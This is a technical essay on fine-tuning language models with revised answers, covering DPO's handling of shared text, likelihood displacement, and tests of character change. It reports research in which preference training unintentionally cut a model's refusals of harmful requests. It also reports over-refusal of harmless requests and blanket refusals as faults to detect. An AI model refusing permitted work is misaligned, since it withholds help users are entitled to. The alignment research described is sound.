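At the first token where the draft and revision differ, the preceding context is still the same for both. DPO raises the score of the revision's token and lowers the score of the draft's token equally strongly, however probable either token was. Ordinary fine-tuning has little effect on a token the model already expects. If the first words to differ are "can" and "can't", DPO acts directly on the choice between them.

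After that point, the same words follow different contexts, so their effects no longer cancel exactly. DPO makes "The report is due tonight" more probable after "You can't sign with her login" and less probable after "You can sign with her login". These effects largely offset each other if the model treats the two contexts alike. In the café example, the first words differ, so the pair has no shared opening. DPO makes the kept sentence about the location more probable as an opening and less probable after praise.

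Text that the revision keeps from the draft therefore limits a change in values much less under DPO than under ordinary fine-tuning, and it should also be less likely to pass on the drafter's hidden habits. But an unchanged opening that has no effect on the loss also does nothing to preserve the model's voice. Training on the rest of the answer changes weights that the model also uses to write openings, so it can still change how the model begins its answers.

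Yao and colleagues compared DPO with SALT on GPT-2, a very small model. SALT scored 0.394 for word overlap, ordinary fine-tuning 0.381 and DPO at best 0.379. They attribute DPO's result to its penalising the entire rejected summary, even though most of the words are fine. This can't be true of an opening that both summaries share, because its terms cancel in DPO's loss, but it may be true of later text.

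In *TAB-PO*, Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe a related problem in structured records, where the good and bad versions may differ by only one label. They argue that DPO spreads its effect over formatting that both versions share and can make the correct label less probable. To counter this, they add an ordinary loss on correct tokens to which the model assigns low probability. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) instead gives more weight within DPO to the tokens that differ between a revised answer and the rejected one.

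### When both probabilities fall

DPO depends only on the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities, so it can shift that gap in favor of the revision while making the revision less probable. Suppose the log-probability of a revision falls from −40 to −45 and that of its draft from −38 to −60. The gap has moved 17 points in the revision's favor, but the model is now about 150 times less likely to write the revision. Other responses have gained the lost probability, and they may be worse than the draft.

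Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* and produced it with single-word answers. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from as high as 0.85 to 0.01, and the probability of "Yes" rose sharply.

A simple model shows how this can happen. Each word has two numbers, one for disagreement and one for emphasis. "No" is (1, 0), "Never" is (2, 1) and "Yes" is (−1, 0). A word's score is the inner product of its numbers with the model's internal state. To favour "No" over "Never", training moves that state by the numbers for "No" minus those for "Never", which is (−1, −1). This lowers the score of "Never" by 3 and that of "No" by 1, but raises that of "Yes" by 1. Training therefore reduces disagreement, which the two answers share, as well as emphasis.

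The same thing happened in safety training. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer each harmful request twice, marked the better answer in each pair and trained the model on the pairs with DPO. In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. The model's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, although the training was meant only to encourage refusals.

A low edit distance did not predict which pairs caused the problem. A better predictor was a score based on the model's internal states. If $H_y$ is the sum of these states over the preferred response and $H_d$ the sum over the rejected one, the score is

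$$\text{CHES} = H_y \cdot H_d - \lVert H_y \rVert^2.$$

Pairs with higher scores showed larger drops in the preferred response's probability. The score is close to zero when the two responses are nearly identical, and the highest scores often came from pairs whose rejected response was longer. An editor who mostly cuts text may therefore produce riskier pairs than one who replaces it. Pairs with one refusal and one harmful answer tended to score lower than pairs of two refusals. If this carries over to revisions, a developer should reserve DPO for pairs in which the editor changed the decision, and use revisions that only improve the wording for ordinary fine-tuning alone.

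Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Adding an ordinary loss on the preferred response also raised the rate, but by less. *DPO-Shift* (2025) multiplies the rejected response's reward $r_\theta(d)$ by a factor $f$ between 0 and 1. These last two remedies undo part of the cancellation, so some of the pull towards the old behaviour returns. DPO-Shift leaves a share $1 - f$ of the opening's term in the loss, and the added ordinary loss applies to all the kept text.

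That tradeoff can be worthwhile. Misra and colleagues compared the methods on simulated user edits. They measured how much the user still had to change each new answer, relative to its length, so lower figures are better. Some users corrected everything they disliked in the training data, and others corrected only part of it.

| Training method | Summaries, full corrections | Summaries, partial corrections | Emails, full corrections | Emails, partial corrections |
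|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT on the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

Partial corrections made SFT nearly useless for summaries. They affect DPO less because it only needs the revision to be better than the draft. But DPO was unstable, and both it and the combined method produced models that tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit. Misra and colleagues trimmed the repetitions before scoring.

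### CLAIR: minimal revisions by a stronger model

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, tested whether preference training works better when the two responses differ less. In their method, CLAIR, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote an answer, and GPT-4 Turbo revised it to be clearer, more correct and more engaging. The prompt told the reviser to improve the answer minimally and copy everything it did not correct. The researchers compared these pairs with three other kinds built from the same 32,000 prompts. Jaccard similarity is the percentage of distinct tokens across two responses that appear in both. Levenshtein distance is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one response into the other.

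| Source of the pair | Jaccard similarity | Levenshtein distance |
|---|---|---|
| CLAIR: answer and minimal revision | 43.11 | 1,108 |
| Two answers by Llama, ranked by GPT-4 Turbo | 39.06 | 1,258 |
| Two answers by other models, already ranked | 18.05 | 1,203 |
| Llama's answer and a new one by GPT-4 Turbo | 24.35 | 1,607 |

The revisions were not minimal. They resembled the drafts only slightly more than two independent Llama answers resembled each other, and they changed far more than the doctors and scribes had changed in their notes.

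D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also introduced Anchored Preference Optimization (APO), a family of losses that specify whether each response should become more or less probable. The version for revisions that are better than the model's usual answers is APO-zero:

$$L_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma\big(r_\theta(y)\big) + \sigma\big(r_\theta(d)\big).$$

APO-zero always raises the probability of the revision and lowers that of the draft. Their gradients on a shared opening cancel exactly only at the start of training, when both rewards are zero. After that, each response's gradient is scaled by its own weight, $\sigma(r)(1-\sigma(r))$, which shrinks as its reward $r$ moves away from zero. A second version, APO-down, lowers both probabilities and is meant for preferred answers that are worse than what the model already writes.

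With APO-zero, CLAIR raised Llama's score on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers, by up to 7.65 points. The largest gain from training on Llama's own ranked answers was 4.65 points. Both figures come from the best of 18 checkpoints, selected by their scores on the test itself, which favours lucky results. On a later version of the test, the gains were closer, at 5.95 and 5.35 points, and on a separate benchmark scored by a model, training on the ranked answers did better.

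Another comparison in the same experiments is more useful for choosing edit depth. The table gives the average change over all checkpoints on the later version of the test. The earlier version is less reliable for this comparison because its SFT results for CLAIR are identical to those for Llama's ranked answers, probably because of a copying error.

| Training method | Minimal revisions | New answers by GPT-4 Turbo |
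|---|---|---|
| SFT on the preferred answer | +0.92 | +2.73 |
| DPO | +2.77 | −4.40 |
| APO-zero | +4.39 | −12.02 |

GPT-4 Turbo wrote the preferred answer in both columns. SFT did better with entirely new answers, while the two contrastive methods did better with revisions and made the model worse when trained on new answers. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues explain that in contrastive training, the model learns from any difference between the responses, relevant or not. But they aimed to improve general quality and did not test honesty or any other value, so it is unknown whether values training shows the same pattern.

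### Small contrasts and deep rewrites

A small difference between draft and revision shows precisely what was wrong with the draft. If the two answers about the signature differ only in the decision and the reason for it, the trainee has little else to learn from the pair. But it may learn too narrow a lesson, and refuse to use a colleague's login while still agreeing to backdate the report. This doesn't always happen, since corrections of one or two tokens taught Qwen3-32B to follow kinds of instruction it had never trained on. Continuing to correct its new mistakes made it better at the trained kinds and worse at the untrained ones, which suggests that a narrow fix becomes more likely the longer training concentrates on the same failures.

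A deep rewrite can explain why a second signature matters to the people who rely on the report, but it also differs from the draft in length, tone and structure. Under SFT, the model copies these features, and the loss is lowest when it shows them as often as the revisions do. Under DPO, the loss keeps falling as the revision becomes more probable relative to the draft. If most revisions are longer than their drafts, the model can keep widening that gap by favouring length, and its answers may end up longer than any revision. *DCRM* (2025) offers a way to rank pairs by this risk. It divides the desired difference, measured by a reward model, by the total difference in wording and probability.

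A developer can use the two kinds of edit at different stages, first running SFT on deep revisions and then preference training on small contrasts. For the second stage, the developer can construct the rejected answer instead of using the original draft. Fodeh and colleagues made theirs by inserting one realistic mistake into a correct record, often a mistake the model had made on other examples. Similarly, a developer could take the deep revision about the signature and change only its decision and main reason back to those of the draft. The two answers would then share their length and voice, and the preferred one would still contain a full explanation. Nobody has tested this for values, and the trainee might never write the altered answer anyway, in which case making it less probable would teach the trainee little.

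## Checking the revised data and the trained model

Before training with any of these methods, a developer should read a few hundred targets and search the rest for known faults, such as the six in the table.

| Fault | What it looks like | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Mention of the draft or critique | "This version is more honest about the forecast" | Search for words such as "revised" and "feedback". Show a judge only the prompt and target, and ask whether the target mentions anything the user has not seen |
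| Apology for an earlier answer | "Sorry, I agreed too quickly", in reply to a first message | Search the opening sentences for apologies, then check whether the conversation contains an earlier answer |
| Repeated ending | The same goodbye three times, or a row of emojis | Count repeated word sequences in each target, and list the most common last sentences in the dataset |
| Blanket refusal | "I can't advise on financial matters", in reply to the café owner | Count refusals among prompts that deserve an answer |
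| Copied draft | The flattering draft comes back unchanged | Compare the two texts wherever the critic found a fault |
| Ignored principle | The principle is honesty, but the revision is only more polite | Have a judge compare the draft and revision on that principle, unlabelled and in random order |

The revision prompt in *Beyond Preferences* includes the line "Do not reference the initial answer directly", an easy precaution against revised answers that mention the draft. The prompt also includes instructions to refuse unsafe requests and keep the answer short. Those instructions suit the pipeline's data, which comes from a collection designed to provoke unsafe answers, but a developer who copied them for advice on business plans might get curt refusals.

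A target identical to its draft is a fault only if the draft needed changing. Bell and colleagues' Reflect doesn't revise drafts that score well on every principle, partly because needless revision can spoil a good answer. If a pipeline stores such scores with its targets, the developer can tell whether an unchanged draft was already good or the revision failed.

Checking whether a revision follows its principle is harder. For tasks with a known answer, *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique passes a second check for relevance and usefulness. The second check is necessary because a model can reach the right answer after a vague critique that didn't help. For advice, which has no known answer, a judge would have to make both checks.

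Revised data still needs checking after extra rounds of revision. *Statutory AI* (2026) ran four rounds of Constitutional AI's critique and revision, then used two judge models to assess the results. Across three sets of results, the judges found that between 14.5% and 42.8% of answers still failed. In one set, one judge put the failure rate at 29.5% and the other at 42.8%.

Such disagreement can mean that a principle is unclear. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) has several leading models judge real conversations against a constitution. A model then traces each disagreement to a section of the constitution and drafts clearer wording for a person to review. The paper also cites evidence that models favour their own text when judging, which is a reason not to let a reviser be the only judge of its revisions.

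### Testing the filter

A developer also needs to know how many faults a filter misses. A technique from *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) can help. To learn which properties of a critique matter, the researchers had models add one kind of error at a time to good human critiques of video captions.

Developers can also plant known flaws in revisions to estimate how many real ones a filter misses. Suppose a developer adds a needless apology to 200 good targets, and the filter catches 160 of them, or 80%. If it also finds 400 genuine cases in the rest of the data, there were probably about 500, and about 100 remain. The true number remaining will be higher if the planted apologies are easier to spot than the real ones.

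Filtering can also change the mix of subjects. If the filter rejects 40% of targets about health but only 5% of the others, the training set will contain much less health advice than the developer planned. The developer can avoid this by generating new revisions for the prompts whose targets were rejected, provided the new revisions eventually pass the filter.

### A small model that learned to repeat itself

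*Constitution or Collapse?* (April 2025) shows what can happen without such checks. It replicates Constitutional AI on Llama 3-8B, a much smaller model than Anthropic's. The model first learned to converse by training on Alpaca-GPT4, a public dataset of instructions with answers by GPT-4.

The model then criticised and revised its own answers to harmful questions from an Anthropic dataset, as in the original supervised stage. This produced about 11,000 conversations, of which 10,000 were used for fine-tuning. In the second stage, the fine-tuned model answered harmful questions twice, and GPT-4o picked the less harmful answer. The model was then trained with DPO on about 5,000 of these pairs.

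The table compares the final model with the one trained only on Alpaca-GPT4. The attacks are harmful requests from the HEx-PHI collection. MT-Bench tests general helpfulness. A model answers a question and then a follow-up, and a judge scores each answer out of 10.

| Measure | Before | After both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 71% | 42% |
| MT-Bench, first answer | 6.84 | 6.63 |
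| MT-Bench, second answer | 5.28 | 4.28 |
| MT-Bench, average | 6.05 | 5.46 |

Harmful answers fell by 29 points, and average helpfulness fell by 9.8%. The paper suggests that helpfulness fell because the model may decline toxic questions. But helpfulness was measured on MT-Bench, which consists of ordinary tasks such as writing and mathematics, and most of the loss was in the second answer.

The paper also found that the final model sometimes could not stop writing, which may be a better explanation. In one example, it repeatedly invited further questions and wished the user a great day, in slightly different words each time. If a first answer ended like this, the repetitions would still be in the conversation when the model answered the follow-up. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

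The paper traces the repetition to the supervised stage, where many of the final revisions contained repeated emojis. On this account, the small model learned the pattern and applied it to whole sentences. That is plausible, but there was no second run with the emojis removed to confirm it. The paper also gives no separate scores for the model after the supervised stage, so DPO may have contributed. Misra and colleagues saw models repeat themselves after DPO on quite different data.

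The paper recommends having a stronger model clean the revisions. Zhang did this before supervised fine-tuning and again before DPO in *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*, a Stanford student project. The cleaning prompt usefully required every refusal to remain a refusal of the same strength. The project reports smooth training curves but no results on new prompts, so it doesn't show that cleaning prevents the repetition.

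It does include a simple measure that a developer can run on both the targets and the trained model's answers:

$$\text{rep}_n = 1 - \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-word sequences}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-word sequences}}.$$

The text "Have a great day" written three times in a row contains nine four-word sequences, four of them distinct, so $\text{rep}_4$ is 1 − 4/9, or 0.56. A short loop at the end of a long answer may barely raise this score, so the project also counts the answers whose ending repeats something earlier in the answer.

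### Why familiar prompts are weak evidence

Clean data and a good score on new prompts of the same kind still don't show that a model's disposition has changed. Suppose a developer trains a model on revised answers about business plans. The model may have become frank in general, or it may have learned only to question sales forecasts. Write "broad" and "narrow" for these two possibilities. A test result $R$ changes the odds between them as follows:

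$$\frac{P(\text{broad} \mid R)}{P(\text{narrow} \mid R)} = \frac{P(R \mid \text{broad})}{P(R \mid \text{narrow})} \times \frac{P(\text{broad})}{P(\text{narrow})}.$$

A test helps distinguish a broadly frank model from a narrowly frank one only if the two would perform differently on it. If both would answer honestly about 95% of new business plans, an honest answer about a plan leaves the odds unchanged. If the broadly frank model would be honest about 90% of bad poems and the narrow one about 30%, an honest verdict on a bad poem triples the odds that the model is broadly frank.

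*Beyond Preferences* trained two copies of Mistral 7B with different constitutions. One included principles drawn from people's statements about how AI should behave, while the other was mostly about clear and detailed writing. The two copies scored almost the same on a general knowledge test (62.4% and 62.1%) and on a test of social bias. But when the researchers read answers to 100 provocative prompts, they found harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of the first copy's answers and 37% of the second's. The constitution made a difference that did not show up on the standard benchmarks. However, the 100 prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts, so the difference may not extend to other situations.

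Lowet and Kurzeja tested much further from their training data. They trained adapters on advice and stories that contained no harmful requests, and their tests included jailbreaks in which an attacker adapts over several turns. With Qwen3.5-4B, the adapters trained on constitution-based documents raised the share of these attacks that the model resisted by about 15 percentage points. The narrow explanation is hard to maintain because nothing in the training documents looked like an attack. Kutasov and colleagues similarly tested a model trained on advice with tool-use tasks.

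A model can also pass such tests by refusing too much. Lowet and Kurzeja checked for this with XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard, which include harmless requests that look harmful, and counted a partial refusal as half a refusal. Their strongest adapters raised resistance to adaptive attacks by about 30 points, but also raised refusals of harmless requests by 10 to 18 points.

The equivalent test for honesty is a case that deserves praise. The developer could change the café's forecast from 400 customers a day to 40, so that a favourable answer may be honest. A model that criticises both plans equally has learned to be negative. The developer could also keep the forecast at 400 and make the user sound more excited or more anxious, which shouldn't change the verdict. Such pairs show which facts a model's advice depends on, and they are easy to write for many subjects.

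### Measuring a change of character

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) developed tests for broader changes in how a model behaves. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B eleven personas, such as sarcastic, loving or concerned with human flourishing. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, wrote the preferred answers with a persona's constitution in its prompt, and the smaller model's ordinary answers were the rejected ones. After DPO on these pairs, each model trained on 12,000 texts in which it described itself or talked to a copy of itself. The results are evidence about the tests and this training method, but not about critique and revision, because the preferred answers were not revised drafts.

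The first test measures which traits a model chooses to show, because models' descriptions of their own personalities are unreliable. The model's instructions name two traits from a list of about 150, such as "pedantic" and "supportive". The model must adopt one without saying which, and answer an ordinary user message. GLM 4.5 Air then judges from the answer which trait the model chose. Elo ratings calculated from 25,000 such choices show how strongly the model prefers each trait.

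Maiya and colleagues then compared the three models' rankings of the traits. Where $d_i$ is the difference between a trait's positions in two rankings of $n$ traits, the Spearman correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}.$$

The correlation between two models' rankings is 1 if the rankings are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. The average correlation between the three models was 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training on the loving persona. The models' preferences also became stronger, and the models avoided traits opposed to the persona, although the constitutions described only desired behaviour.

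Three models that began with different characters evidently moved towards the same one. That doesn't prove it was the intended character, since all three imitated the same teacher and would have picked up its other habits too. The teacher was also the judge, so it may have been responding to its own way of expressing a trait. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that model judges can introduce bias and circularity, and recommend human raters and a second judge.

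The second test measures whether the model keeps its persona when prompted to drop it. The researchers took 500 ordinary prompts and added one of eight instructions, such as to stop role-playing or to answer in a neutral style. They then used a small classifier to predict the persona from the answer. Models given a persona only by their system prompt often returned to the usual assistant style, while the trained models kept theirs more reliably on average.

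Persistence is not always desirable, however. If a user asks for a neutral style, the model should normally stop joking. A test for honesty should separate honesty from tone by asking the model to change its tone and checking whether its advice stays the same.

In a third test, the untrained model wrote the first answer, and the trained model continued after the user said, "Tell me more." The classifier's F1 score, which is 1 if it identifies every persona correctly, was 0.95 for Llama, 0.86 for Qwen and 0.95 for Gemma. Without the training on self-descriptions and conversations, the scores were 0.79, 0.66 and 0.84. This test is easy to adapt to critique-and-revise training, because the original model can write flattering drafts for new prompts. The developer puts one in the conversation as the first answer and checks whether the trained model corrects it or keeps praising the plan.

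All three tests mainly measure manner. Maiya and colleagues say their training changes manner more than content. In their opening example, models with five different personas all decline to help a user buy steroids. A developer who wants to change the decisions a model makes has to measure those decisions as well.

Ability tests should also be checked individually, because an average can hide a drop on one of them. Maiya and colleagues report little or no loss of ability except with a deliberately misaligned persona. But with the flourishing persona, whose description includes telling hard truths, Qwen's score on TruthfulQA fell from 54.7% to 47.9%. TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. The standard errors were about 1.2 points, so the drop is unlikely to be chance.

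### An experiment on edit depth

A direct test of edit depth would start with one set of prompts. The trainee would write one draft for each prompt, at temperature 1 and without special instructions. An editor would then produce the seven versions of each draft listed in the table, and a separate fresh copy of the trainee would train on each version.

| Version | What differs from the draft | Compare with | What a difference would show |
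|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited draft | Nothing | The untrained model | The effect of further training on its own text |
| Wording edits | About 30% of the words, with the same meaning | Unedited draft | The effect of a little new wording |
| Faithful paraphrase | Nearly all the words, with the same meaning | Wording edits | The effect of much more new wording |
| Changed decision | About 30% of the words, including any bad advice | Wording edits | The effect of better decisions |
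| Changed reasons | About 30% of the words, including the decision and the reasons for it | Changed decision | The effect of better reasons |
| Full rewrite | Nearly all the words, with the same decision and reasons as the version above | Changed reasons | The effect of keeping less of the draft |
| Answer by an unrelated model | Everything, but with the same decision and reasons again | Full rewrite | The effect of another model's style |

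The developer writes down the decision and reasons for each prompt before any editing, so that they stay the same across versions. A copy of the model being trained can make all the edits if it is capable enough. Otherwise, one outside editor has to make them all, because changing editors between versions would introduce a new style.

A model fine-tuned on the unedited drafts is an essential control. Lowet and Kurzeja trained a second set of adapters on documents made in nearly the same way from a handbook on careful work, which contained no values. These adapters made the model less resistant to attacks and less likely to refuse harmless requests. Fine-tuning can change a model's conduct even if the data has nothing to do with values, so comparing the trained model only with the original would mix that effect with the effect of the edits.

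Drafts that already give good advice should stay in the experiment too. If the developer used only drafts with bad advice, the unedited version would contain bad advice more often than the trainee normally gives it, and every other version would look better by comparison. In the version with changed decisions, the developer can replace 30% of the words in a good draft without changing its meaning.

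All seven answers to a prompt should have nearly the same number of tokens. Explanations take space, so the version with changed decisions needs other content of similar length. In the signature example, that version could include when to ring the manager and what to put in the message, while the next version uses the space to explain why the second signature matters. The developer should drop a prompt from every version if any answer is too long or too short. If each of the six new answers independently has a 90% chance of fitting, only 0.9⁶, or about 53%, of the prompts remain. An experiment that needs 10,000 prompts should therefore start with about 19,000.

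The design also separates the effect of keeping less of the draft from the general effect of new wording. Write $B$ for the rate of bad advice on new subjects after training on each version. The quantity of interest is

$$(B_{\text{rewrite}} - B_{\text{reasons}}) - (B_{\text{paraphrase}} - B_{\text{wording}}).$$

Suppose the rates are 5% for full rewrites, 10% for changed reasons, 19% for paraphrases and 20% for wording edits. The result is (5 − 10) − (19 − 20) = −4 points. Replacing more of the text lowers the rate by one point when the meaning stays the same and by five when the decision and reasons have improved. This would support the idea that text kept from the original draft limits how much the model's values change. A result near zero would suggest that a developer can edit the decision and reasons and leave the rest of the draft unchanged.

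Chance differences between training runs could easily hide an effect of that size. If the rate of bad advice has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between runs, and each version has $k$ runs, the standard error of the difference between two versions is

$$\text{SE} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{k}}.$$

With $\sigma$ at 3 points, three runs per version give a standard error of about 2.4 points for the difference between two versions, and reducing it to 1 point takes 18 runs per version. The quantity above combines four versions, so its standard error is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. Seven versions with 18 runs each make 126 runs, which is affordable only for a small model. A developer with less money could run only the wording edits, paraphrases, changed reasons and full rewrites.

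The developer should measure style in the targets and in each trained model's answers, including answers on subjects that don't involve values. The obvious measures are total length, sentence length, common openings and endings, lists, exclamation marks, warnings and repeated word sequences. The developer should also record the targets' perplexity under the trainee before fine-tuning. A classifier like the one in *Open Character Training* can detect differences that these measures miss. If it can often use a model's haiku or soup recipe to identify which version of the data the model was trained on, style has spread beyond the subjects covered in training.

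These measurements help explain the results on advice. Suppose the model trained on full rewrites scores higher on advice than the one trained on changed reasons, but its answers are also much more cautious in tone. The judge may be rewarding the caution. The developer can test this by having another model reduce each answer to a one-sentence recommendation, and then judging only those sentences. If the advantage disappears, the full rewrites probably changed the model's tone more than its advice.
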